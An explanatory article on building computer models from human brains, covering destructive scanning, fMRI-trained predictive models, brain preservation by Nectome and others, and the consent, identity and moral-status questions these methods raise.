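# Destructive brain scanning, consent and the ethics of building AI from human neural data

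## Two ways to build a computer model from a human brain

There are two ways to make a computer model from a human brain. One starts with a person who has died. Technicians preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices, image every slice, reconstruct the wiring from the images and run the reconstruction as software. Nobody has yet done this with a whole human brain. The other starts with a living volunteer. Researchers record the volunteer's brain activity while they watch a film or follow a story, combine the recordings with other people's, and train an AI model on the combined data. Laboratories do this routinely, and it leaves the volunteer's brain intact.

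### Structure and activity

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a neuron adds up its inputs until the total crosses a threshold, then fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse. The spike travels down a long fibre called the axon to a synapse, the junction with the next neuron, and makes that neuron more or less likely to fire, depending on the type of synapse. Synapses are a few hundred nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and a human brain has more than 100 trillion of them. A map of neurons and the synapses that join them is called a connectome.

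A brain's structure is its wiring and the molecules that set how strongly and how fast each connection works. Its activity is the pattern of electrical spikes its neurons fire from moment to moment. Structure can outlast death if someone preserves the tissue well, but activity stops when the brain does, so it can be measured only in a living person.

Evidence from a very small animal suggests that neither approach can stand in for the other. Neuroscientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986, but computer models of the worm still reproduce only a few of its behaviours, often inaccurately. In *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a set of interviews from MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough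 information to simulate a brain. Among the missing information, Mineault lists the strength and delay of synapses and the electrical properties of the neurons they connect, none of which can be determined from the number of synapses between two neurons.

Inferring a brain's structure from outward behaviour looks no easier. Some enthusiasts have proposed rebuilding a person from a lifelong record of what that person sensed and did. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimate in *Whole Brain Emulation* that a brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, while a lifetime of such recording comes to less than 2 × 10^14 bits. That is at most two bits per synapse, and the same data would also have to specify which neurons connect to which.

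### Preserving, scanning and emulating a brain

The first step is to preserve the brain. Around the time of death, a team fixes it with chemicals, cools it, or both, so that its fine structure will last for years. The procedure ends any prospect of the person recovering through present medicine. It leaves the brain whole, with its wiring in place but no activity.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method of destructive scanning, in which workers cut a chemically preserved brain into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image them with an electron microscope. The images for one human brain would fill about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. The process leaves only slices of the brain, or no tissue at all if the method mills it away.

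Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome. Electron microscopy shows little about which receptors and signalling chemicals each synapse uses, so the images may lack details that affected how that particular brain worked, and these can't be recovered once the tissue is gone.

In the last step, modellers give every digital neuron and synapse its numerical properties, connect them according to the connectome, and run the network, ideally inside a simulated body that supplies sights and sounds and turns the network's output into movement or speech. To set those properties, they would want recordings from the same brain while it was alive, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues make recording the first step of their pipeline. This is barely possible in humans today. Implanted electrodes record from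 hundreds of neurons, perhaps 1,200 at best. For the other 86 billion, modellers would have to infer each cell's behaviour from its structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

By the end of this process, the person is dead, their brain has been destroyed, and the result is a computer program. Whether anything of the person remains in the program is a disputed philosophical question that microscopy cannot settle.

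Sandberg and Bostrom were pessimistic about scanning a brain without destroying it. A living brain moves with every pulse and breath, by hundreds of micrometres in cats, and a scanner outside the skull has to see through about 150 millimetres of tissue without killing it with heat or radiation. They thought magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) was the only non-invasive candidate even in principle, and the diffusion of water in living tissue limits it to details of about 7.7 micrometres. The experts they gathered thought emulation would need a resolution of about 5 nanometres, more than a thousand times finer. The remaining options were very invasive probes threaded through blood vessels, or nanomachines that do not exist.

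Brain mapping is still a long way from covering a whole human brain. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) reports the largest complete map so far, of the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the short companion to their report.

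### Recording a brain and training a model

Neural recording is much less invasive than destructive scanning, but it captures much less of the brain. Two common methods work from outside the skull. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up voltage changes at the scalp within milliseconds, but each reading sums the signals of millions of neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with neural activity. It covers the whole brain in blocks of about a cubic millimetre, and each block averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, compares this to shrinking a modern phone video to a single grey pixel. Implanted electrodes can resolve single neurons, but they require surgery, cause small injuries to the tissue, and cover only a tiny region.

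What the volunteer gives up at this stage is some hours and some information. The brain stays where it was and goes on changing.

Next, researchers match the recordings to what each volunteer was seeing or hearing and combine them into a dataset. In the Meta paper *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people who had watched films, listened to podcasts or done similar tasks. The volunteers lose nothing they had before, but other people can now store, share and analyse a record of their brain responses.

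In training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions come close to the recordings. The Meta team used 25 of the 720 people for the main training and the other 695 to test how well the model worked for people it had not been trained on. In every test dataset, the model predicted the group's average response more accurately than most individual members' recordings did. The weights therefore mostly capture what brains have in common, and any one volunteer has only a faint influence on them. This is only partly reassuring, because the team could also tune the model to a new person with at most an hour of that person's recordings, which made its predictions for them more accurate. Meta has published the weights, so a volunteer who has second thoughts cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

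### Emulation, simulation and prediction

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the system's inner causal workings at some chosen level of detail. Most of the field has adopted this distinction, though people often use the two words interchangeably.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. They describe a system with an internal state x that changes step by step under a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input. Its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs, and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Real brains do not quite fit this definition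 because they are noisy and probably chaotic, so even a perfect copy would drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the copy's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so that it behaves in a way the original might have.

A familiar example of emulation is the software that lets a laptop play games written for an old console. It reproduces the console's processor and memory, so a game runs as it did on the console, even in parts that the emulator's programmers never tried.

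Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate simulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, though, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it. A true emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

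A model that only predicts brain responses does less than either. It works like a tide table, which accurately forecasts the water level in a harbour from past measurements without reproducing the movement of the water. The Meta model is of this kind. It takes a film clip as input and outputs the fMRI signal that the clip would probably evoke, but it does not remember the film, form an opinion of it or make decisions about it.

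A high score for predicting brain activity is weak evidence that a model works like a brain. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that had processed only written text and yet predicted activity in the brain's auditory cortex. They could do this because they had represented word length, and words with more letters tend to have more sounds. When Toneva's group disrupted this information, the models could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

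### Where the idea came from

The physicist J. D. Bernal imagined in 1929 that artificial parts might replace the brain cell by cell without breaking the continuity of consciousness. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a procedure for this in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and retold it in *After Life* (1989). A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of an awake patient's brain, writes a program that models that layer, and checks the program's signals against those of the tissue. The patient can press a button to switch from the tissue to the program, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes the layer and moves down to the next. Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the program wakes up in a new one.

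Moravec's surgeon records a living brain and destroys it in the same operation, and the gradual handover is meant to answer the worry that the patient simply dies. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that this method would come first, because the machinery would have to connect with living tissue at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre while the brain kept working, and anyone who could build it could more easily take a dead brain apart.

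Their own roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It replaced the thought experiment with a list of required capabilities, namely scanning, interpreting the scan and running a very large model, and it tried to state the assumptions behind the plan. The most important is that below some level of detail, finer than whole brain regions and coarser than individual atoms, the particulars stop affecting how the brain behaves. If no such level exists, they wrote, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Forecasts in this field deserve some caution. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote in 1989 that a complete analysis of the connections in a human-sized brain was "only a few decades away". Thirty-seven years later, that cubic millimetre is the largest piece of human brain to have been mapped in this way.

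### The hope for human-like AI

Moravec wanted a way for people to keep up with intelligent machines, while others want to make the machines more like people. Emulation appeals to them partly because it might not require anyone to understand intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom supposed that thinking would emerge from a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect each other, even if the builders couldn't explain it. Language models already match people at many tasks with an architecture quite unlike a brain's, so the case for emulation now depends less on capability than on the possibility that a mind built like ours would have values and failings that people recognise.

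Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope with unfamiliar situations, work out what others mean, and cooperate. Some of the proposals they review depend on detailed models of brain structure and activity. Others depend on recordings from living brains, either to train "digital twins" that imitate a brain's activity and its owner's behaviour, or to fine-tune an existing AI system so that its internal representations resemble human ones.

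Mineault and colleagues themselves raise the objection that humans wage war and favour their own kind. A straightforward copy would carry over these vices along with the virtues. Choosing an admirable person to copy does not solve the problem, because a copy with small errors or different experiences could turn out quite differently, much as identical twins do. Mineault and colleagues recommend borrowing particular traits, such as robust perception and the ability to model other minds, instead of copying a whole person. That is sensible for anyone who only wants safer AI, but it gives up Moravec's goal.

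Another weakness of recordings as a source of human-like AI is that they capture so little of the brain. Toneva reports some encouraging results from "brain-tuning", in which researchers adjust a language model to fit recordings of people listening to natural speech. The tuned models predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, and they rely on more than word length. This is progress in modelling how people process speech, but it is not evidence that a tuned model acquires human judgement or kindness.

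### Consent, identity, moral status and law

Both ways of building a model raise four questions. The first is what a person would have to understand for their consent to count. Someone who agrees to destructive scanning cannot change their mind once their brain has been sliced, and may be agreeing on behalf of a program that could become conscious years later. A volunteer in an fMRI study risks far less, but signs the consent form before anyone knows which models the recordings will train.

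The question of personal identity arises mainly for emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom ranked the possible levels of success, from a list of the brain's parts, to an emulation that keeps most of one person's memories and skills, to one that is correctly described as a continuation of that person. They did not examine the highest levels, which they considered poorly understood, but those levels matter most to someone deciding whether to be scanned. Catherine Liang, another of the MIT researchers interviewed by the McGovern Institute, sees catastrophic risks if the process only makes a copy while the original dies.

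A program has moral status if it can itself be wronged. When enthusiasts made simulated fruit flies play video games in September 2026, one commenter worried that this was torture. Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. Few people would dismiss the worry so quickly for a working emulation of a human, which might ask its operators not to switch it off.

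Several legislatures have begun to protect neural data, meaning information obtained by measuring a nervous system. These laws may or may not cover images of a dead person's brain, the weights of a model trained on data from hundreds of volunteers, or an emulation that objects to how its owner plans to use it.

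## How a whole brain is preserved

Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation is the best-tested way to keep a whole brain's wiring readable. Aurelia Song developed it at 21st Century Medicine, a cryobiology company in California, and published it with the cryobiologist Greg Fahy in 2015. She later co-founded Nectome, which wants to offer it to dying people. Song (2026), in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, recalls that she was combining a technique from neuroscience with one from cryonics. Neuroscientists could fix a brain with chemicals almost at once but had no plan for keeping it intact for a century. Cryonics organisations, which store the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, could keep a brain cold indefinitely but damaged it while preparing it.

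### The four steps

The team first washes out the blood. A surgeon puts a tube into the circulation, and a pump pushes a rinsing solution through it. Every later chemical has to reach the brain through its capillaries, the narrowest blood vessels, and stagnant blood clogs them. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on rats that had gone without circulation for 30 minutes while still warm. Rinsing the vessels made it much easier to perfuse the brain (push fluid through its vessels) afterwards. After an hour without circulation, rinsing made no difference, and the brains froze solid.

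Next the pump delivers an aldehyde, usually glutaraldehyde. Aldehydes form chemical links between neighbouring proteins and turn the tissue's contents into a gel. This stops the cells' metabolism and the self-digestion that begins when they lose oxygen. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* stresses that the resulting brain is dead.

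The third step protects against ice, whose crystals tear cell membranes and let their contents leak out. The team replaces much of the tissue's water with a cryoprotectant, an antifreeze such as ethylene glycol. They have to do this slowly because the blood–brain barrier, the lining of the brain's blood vessels, lets water through more easily than cryoprotectant. A strong solution in the vessels therefore pulls water out of the brain faster than the antifreeze can get in, and the tissue shrivels. Fixation gives the team time to avoid this, because fixed tissue does not decay while the concentration slowly rises. Even so, Song found the barrier the hardest part of the project, and perfusing for longer did not prevent the dehydration. In a rat, washing, fixing and adding cryoprotectant took her nine hours.

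Without fixation, a brain can shrink so much that its structure is hard to make out under a microscope. An abstract on the Lifeboat Foundation's website describes rabbit brains perfused with M22, a cryoprotectant mixture that hardens into glass instead of ice. The researchers saw no ice damage, but the brains had shrunk enough to distort and obscure their anatomy. When thin fibres are pressed together, it becomes very hard to see where one stops and the next begins. The same researchers also examined small pieces of human cortex from brains that had received M22. The cells were dehydrated but mostly intact, and partly diluting the solution returned the cortex's large pyramidal neurons to their normal shape. Some of the damage may therefore be reversible, although a cell regaining its shape is much weaker evidence than a fibre traced to its synapses.

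The last step is to cool the brain, which slows the remaining chemical reactions. Song's original method stored the brain at −135 °C, where the cryoprotectant is a solid glass. Nectome now plans to use −32 °C, which is much easier to maintain and still forms no ice if the tissue contains enough cryoprotectant. The company's scientists estimate from reaction rates that at about −35 °C key molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1% in roughly 6,000 years, according to Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026). In the longest direct test Song describes, half a rat brain spent twelve hours in an oven at 60 °C, which she equates to at least a week at room temperature. It came out looking almost the same as the half she had kept cold. This is good evidence that a fixed brain would survive a delay in transport, but rather weak evidence that it would last thousands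 of years.

### The rabbit and the pig

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain mapping at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, started the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010. Images from cryonics did not look like the tissue he was used to. They were single two-dimensional frames, and the tissue was so dehydrated that he could not tell whether each synapse could be traced back to the neurons it joins. He raised $100,000 from the entrepreneur Saar Wilf for a prize. Entrants had to preserve a whole brain so that its connections stayed traceable and would very probably last a hundred years. The foundation's *Prize Overview* sets out two stages, one for a small mammal and one for a large mammal. The second stage required surgery good enough for a hospital to use on a human patient.

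Song's team won the first stage with a rabbit brain in February 2016, narrowly ahead of a group at the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology, and the second with a pig brain in 2018. Hayworth supervised in person. Song says he spent three days in her laboratory, from dawn until after dark, while she preserved, cooled, rewarmed and processed the two brains, and that he put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he had to leave them. He then took the samples to Janelia, where he did the final cutting and imaging.

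No laboratory can image a whole pig brain at the resolution Hayworth needed, so he sampled it. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes how he watched the brain come out of cold storage and warm up, and looked for ice damage as technicians cut it into blocks and then into slices 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres thick. He found none. He then chose one spot pseudo-randomly in each of four slices. At each spot, an ion beam repeatedly shaved off a very thin layer and an electron microscope photographed the fresh surface, until the images made up a solid block. The images had resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres in all three dimensions, fine enough to see a synapse and follow the thin fibres leading to it.

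He judged the results with Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist who maps brain wiring. They traced neurons through the stacks of images and checked whether membranes, synapses and the sacs of neurotransmitter inside them looked as they do in ordinary laboratory tissue. The pig's synapses matched those in other brains fixed for mapping. The main flaw was clumps of misplaced fat molecules inside cells, called myelin figures, which did not seem to interfere with tracing.

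The four pig volumes imaged at 16 nanometres total about 22,000 cubic micrometres, roughly a 45,000th of a cubic millimetre, so they are limited evidence about the entire brain. If a quarter of the brain had been badly preserved, four randomly chosen spots would all have missed it nearly a third of the time. Hayworth also imaged several other regions, with similar results, and the lack of visible ice damage is some evidence that preservation was widespread. But when he announced the rabbit result, in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize*, he said that "every neuron and synapse looks beautifully preserved across the entire brain", which is more than any set of samples can establish. The foundation was more careful about patients, calling a single laboratory demonstration insufficient and not supporting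 offering the method to people.

### Only after death is declared

The prize-winning method starts on a living animal. Song anaesthetises it deeply, connects the pumps and switches its circulation from heart to pump without interruption, much as surgeons do in a bypass operation. Nobody may do this to a person, however ill or willing, because connecting the pumps and stopping the heart would kill them.

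Nectome therefore plans to work alongside assisted dying, the legal, voluntary ending of a patient's life with medical help. The patient would swallow drugs prescribed by an independent doctor, and the surgeons would wait. Borys Wróbel, Nectome's chief scientist, says in *Huge leap for brain preservation*, a *New Scientist* article, that "after it is legal to do so, we would start the surgery." The plan can work only if some cells can still be saved after the patient is legally dead. The preservation researcher Brian Wowk has argued that declaring death when blood stops flowing is a practical decision and not a strict biological boundary, according to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026).

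Song first hoped the gap was about two hours, in which case she could have worked with hospices and waited for people to die in their own time. One of the brains that changed her mind belonged to a 46-year-old man with the motor neurone disease ALS, who had an assisted death and donated his body to research. She began perfusing it about 90 minutes after he died, much sooner than an emergency cryonics team usually manages. She believes it is the best-preserved whole human brain in the world, but some regions received no fluid. Even where the fluid got through, the electron microscope showed swelling around the capillaries, and the dense mesh of fibres and synapses between the cell bodies was blurry. Hayworth reviewed the images and did not think the tissue was traceable. Every other human brain Song had preserved after an appreciable delay failed too.

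### Why minutes matter

When the heart stops, the brain's small vessels soon become hard to reopen, even if a pump restores the pressure, which physiologists call "no-reflow". *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026) lists its causes: obstructions inside the vessels, pressure from swollen cells outside them, contraction of the cells that wrap around them, and eventually the breakdown of the vessel wall. Tissue beyond a blocked capillary gets no fixative, so its own enzymes continue to break it down.

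The evidence comes mostly from animals, and Kalfus and colleagues reviewed 60 studies. In one experiment, researchers pumped a suspension of black carbon particles into rabbits and looked for parts of the brain that stayed pale because the carbon hadn't reached them. The carbon reached the whole brain if circulation had stopped for less than 5 minutes. Small gaps appeared by 7.5 minutes, and by 15 minutes about half the brain stayed pale. Another group measured the pressure needed to fill a rabbit's whole brain, which rose above roughly 50 millimetres of mercury after 10 minutes without circulation, 70 after 15 and 103 after 30.

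The damage is also patchy, so a few samples can easily miss it. Kalfus and colleagues describe one proposed explanation, in which a brain starved of oxygen loses its normal ability to adjust its vessels and even out the flow between regions. The areas that clear their thick, stagnant blood first then offer the least resistance and take most of the incoming fluid, leaving the others blocked. In their own pig study, Kalfus and colleagues found poorer preservation in the white matter, which connects distant parts of the brain, and especially where the territories of the major arteries meet.

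Kalfus and colleagues combined the studies and found a rapid decline but no sharp cut-off. At 15 minutes, the share of the brain that carbon reached ranged from about 5% to 90%. Most of this spread probably comes from differences in method, since the individual experiments that varied only the delay showed a much steadier decline. Some treatments also keep the vessels open for longer. Giving rabbits the sugar alcohol mannitol before a 15-minute stoppage cut the unfilled area from 51% to 8%, and piglets that surgeons had cooled to 18 °C still had measurable flow in every region after an hour. In human preservation, these treatments would be given before the circulation stops, while the patient is still alive, and the reviewers point out that extending the window this way would raise ethical and legal problems as well as practical ones. They also disclose that they work for organisations that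 provide brain preservation, and these organisations disagree about how long the window is.

### The pig experiments of 2026

*Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (Song et al., 2026) describes a version of the method that begins after the animal's heart has stopped. Song's earlier work on rats had suggested a limit of twelve minutes and the use of a blood thinner. Her team then rehearsed the surgery on pig carcasses until they could finish it in under ten minutes. They chose adult pigs because a pig's heart, vessels and brain resemble ours. They varied the time between cardiac arrest and the start of the blood washout, then examined the brains with light microscopes and three-dimensional electron microscopy.

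The reported window for preservation is about 14 minutes. Within it, membranes were clean, mitochondria (the cell's power units) were intact and fibres could be traced. At about 18 minutes, the cells had clearly broken down. Kalfus and colleagues report that preservation succeeded in one pig after 13.8 minutes and failed in two others, after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. So the 14-minute window comes from the longest delay that worked, in one animal. The real limit for that pig could have been 17 minutes, and another pig with narrower vessels, or a less successful operation, might have failed at 12. The results fit what other laboratories know about no-reflow, and I see no reason to doubt that speed matters a great deal, but three animals are too few to fix a deadline to the minute.

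Nectome works to the shorter limit of twelve minutes, and only for what Song calls a quick respiratory death. In a slow death, the brain is starved of oxygen before the heart stops, so damage begins before the twelve minutes are counted. The fastest surgery she has recorded on a pig took 4 minutes and 30 seconds, and the tissue from that animal appeared traceable. At that speed, a team working on a person would have about seven minutes left to declare death and deal with anything that went wrong.

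Song also demonstrated the method to Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the grant-making Survival and Flourishing Fund, who came to Nectome's laboratory to decide whether to recommend funding. Critch watched Song give a rat the blood thinner and then a simulated assisted death, and timed a five-minute wait after its heart stopped. When the brain was ready, he used a random number generator to choose four slices from each half and had Berkeley's electron microscopy laboratory image them. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged the brain traceable, and Nectome received a $550,000 investment on his recommendation. The random selection and outside imaging make this a better test than most companies would volunteer for. But it used only one rat, and the two images Song presents from it are very large views of single slices, which show good membranes but not whether a fibre can be followed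 in depth. The three-dimensional evidence comes from the pigs, and Future Timeline credits one of those images to Hayworth, who also judged the prizes.

### How other methods compare

Most of the world's stored brains were preserved by a much simpler method, immersion fixation. A brain bank removes the brain and puts it in a jar of formaldehyde solution, which soaks in from the surface. Blocked blood vessels do not matter, but the deep tissue keeps decaying until the formaldehyde reaches it, so preservation is slower and less even than with perfusion.

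Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue*, examined nine human brains fixed after delays of 2.5 to 96 hours and one dog brain fixed after 1.5 hours. All of them showed swelling, shrinkage and partly broken membranes, and the dog's showed the least. Many images of such tissue also contain pale gaps between the cells, with what looks like debris where thin fibres ought to be. Only one brain was preserved by immersion alone, and it also had the longest delay, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Two of the donors had used medical aid in dying, yet their brains were fixed after about 4 and 20 hours, so a planned death does not help preserve the tissue unless a team is standing by.

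The same study also found some evidence that brain structure can survive when preservation starts late. In some samples, the researchers followed synaptic structures through consecutive sections, though each series had only ten sections of 80 nanometres, less than a thousandth of a millimetre in total. Light microscopes also showed intact fibres in tissue that looked bad under the electron microscope, which suggests that some of the apparent loss may come from sample preparation.

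Fixed brains can be stored cheaply in fluid, without a freezer, and keep their visible structure for years or decades. Their chemistry holds up less well. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* notes that the antibodies researchers use to locate particular proteins gradually stop recognising their targets. A brain bank can add cryoprotectant later by soaking the brain in it. But in *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, the solution took about 10 months to spread evenly through a whole human brain, and brains frozen too soon showed what looked like ice damage.

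The timing problem is worst for conventional cryonics, because its teams usually respond after a natural death, sometimes hours or days later. Perfusion is then poor, and tissue that the cryoprotectant fails to reach will freeze. In *Less Dead* (2026), which announces Nectome's service, Song writes that no one has shown cryonics to produce a traceable brain even under ideal conditions. She is selling a competing product, but the shrinkage of the rabbit brains in M22 supports her claim. The case for cryonics is that it leaves the molecules largely unaltered, whereas nobody knows how to undo the links that aldehydes form. That could be a good reason to prefer cryonics for someone who hopes to wake up in their own repaired body, but it is a poor reason for someone who wants a scan.

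Researchers also disagree about whether traceability is the right test. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, think it may be too strict. Bubbles in dying tissue can squash a fibre until today's microscopes cannot trace it, and a synapse's sacs can burst while their molecules remain close by. With better instruments, researchers might one day work out the original arrangement from what remains. Song answers that a brain can become untraceable in many ways and stay traceable in only a few, so without evidence people should assume the worst. Her position is safer for anyone paying for preservation, because they can check traceability now but cannot check what future instruments will recover. Still, McKenzie and colleagues are right that nobody has shown that an untraceable brain has lost everything.

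### What nobody has shown

No experiment has recovered any function from a brain after aldehyde fixation. In February 2025 a separate team restored electrical activity in frozen mouse brain tissue, but it used a small sample and a different technique. The pig experiments show that structure survives, but whether that structure holds a person's memories won't be tested until the next stage, when someone tries to read it.

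No one has published a whole human brain that is traceable throughout. McKenzie and colleagues made this point in 2024, and it remained true after the 90-minute brain. Harms's *Nectome* describes a visit in April 2026, when the company was already selling preservations in advance. Song hoped to win accreditation from Hayworth's foundation and begin preserving people that year. In May, Hoodline reported that Nectome planned to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months and would require them to donate their bodies for research. No report of a Nectome human case appears to have followed. The first volunteer's preservation would therefore test whether a surgical team can do within twelve minutes in a dying person what it has done in a handful of pigs.

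## How a brain is scanned and turned into a running model

A preserved brain has to be taken apart before a microscope can trace the wiring inside it. Researchers have turned brain tissue into a running model only for very small animals, chiefly the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly.

### Staining, cutting and imaging

Brain tissue has very little contrast under an electron microscope, so technicians soak it in heavy metals such as osmium, which collect in the cell membranes and make them stand out. They then set the tissue in hard resin so that it survives very fine cutting. Nobody knows how to reverse the staining or remove the resin and restore the tissue to its original state.

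The slices have to be thin because the fibres lie so close together that, in a thick slice, a fibre just above or below blurs into the one the researchers want to follow. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, describe two ways to avoid this. In the first, a machine shaves the block into sections about a thousandth as thick as a hair and collects them on flexible tape, and a microscope then images them one after another. The sections survive, so a laboratory can go back to one that came out badly. The second is to image each layer before removing it, as Hayworth did with the pig brain. His ion beam destroyed each layer, so the images are the only record of it.

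Light microscopes are cheaper and faster than electron microscopes, but they normally blur anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, and many of the structures that matter are ten or twenty times smaller. Expansion microscopy gets round this by infusing the tissue with a polymer similar to the one in nappies, which, as Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer*, swells and stretches the tissue up to twenty times in each direction. At twentyfold expansion, 200 nanometres in the swollen tissue correspond to 10 in the original. A whole human brain at that size would fill nearly 10,000 litres, so laboratories would have to work in slabs. Expanded tissue also takes fluorescent labels that pick out particular proteins in colour, such as the receptors at a synapse, whereas electron microscopes produce only shades of grey. But so far, almost all the maps that show individual synapses come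 from electron microscopes.

### Tracing the neurons

Researchers train the tracing software on neurons traced by hand. The software can wrongly split one neuron into several pieces or merge two into one. Merges are a serious error for modellers because they create connections that the animal never had. People therefore proofread the result. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which has far more branches. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that wants to automate proofreading, estimates that it accounts for more than 95% of the cost of a connectome.

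Two recent inventions have reduced that labour. One is Google's PATHFINDER, which uses a neural network trained on the shapes of real neurons to reject joins that would produce an implausible one. Schons reports that it makes human proofreading about 80 times faster, at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If one proofreader works at that pace, a cubic millimetre still takes nearly 15,000 hours, or about seven working years, and a human brain would take about nine million working years.

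E11 Bio's approach makes neurons easier to tell apart by having each cell produce its own combination of marker proteins. Software can then use these combinations as a colour code to match fragments of the same cell. Only living cells make proteins, so a person who wanted their brain scanned this way would presumably need the treatment before dying.

### How much anyone has mapped

| Tissue | Neurons | State of the map |
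|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), whole nervous system | about 300 | about ten complete maps |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | about 100,000 | imaging complete, proofreading under way |
| Female fruit fly, brain | about 139,000 | complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | complete |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about 120,000 | software tracing complete, few neurons proofread |
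| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex (H01) | about 16,000 | software tracing complete, 104 neurons proofread |

The newest of these maps is of a male fly. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, from September 2026, describes it as the first complete map of the brain and nerve cord of an adult male animal. The earlier map of the female brain did not include the nerve cord, which matters to modellers because it carries the brain's commands to the legs and wings.

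Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). A fly's brain occupies about 0.04 cubic millimetres and a human brain about 1.2 million, which makes the human brain some 30 million times larger.

H01, the human sample, came from a patient with epilepsy, and Jain and Lichtman give the size of its data as 1.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Multiplying by 1.2 million gives 1.68 million petabytes, or roughly 1.7 zettabytes, for a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes in their full report and 1 to 1.4 on its website. This twofold gap probably comes from different assumptions about how many bytes are stored for each cube of scanned tissue. If researchers divide the brain into cubes 10 nanometres across, a cubic millimetre contains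 10^15 of them, which makes one petabyte at one byte per cube and two petabytes at two. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* gives a lower figure, in the hundreds of exabytes (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte).

Recent compression methods make these differences less important. They shrink such data by up to 128 times, enough to reduce 1.7 zettabytes to about 13 exabytes. That is still a huge archive, but storing it looks easier than imaging the tissue or checking the tracing.

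### What a mouse brain would cost

The next target is a mouse brain, which has a volume of roughly 450 cubic millimetres. Zimmer (2025) reports in *The New York Times* that in 2016 the US government began a $100 million effort to scan one cubic millimetre of a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging the whole brain would cost $200–300 million and require 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. Proofreading would cost a further $7–21 billion, and the project could last 17 years.

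Estimates have since fallen a long way. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions and later ones in the tens of millions. In a proposal for the think tank IFP, Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne expect the cost to fall to nearer $30 million soon, and ask Congress for $150 million to map five small mammals. Payne runs E11 Bio, whose technology the plan relies on. These forecasts come from people building the tools, and the largest mapping efforts now under way aim at 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. The forecasts are reasonable evidence that the old estimate is out of date, but not that anyone can yet map a whole mouse brain for $30 million.

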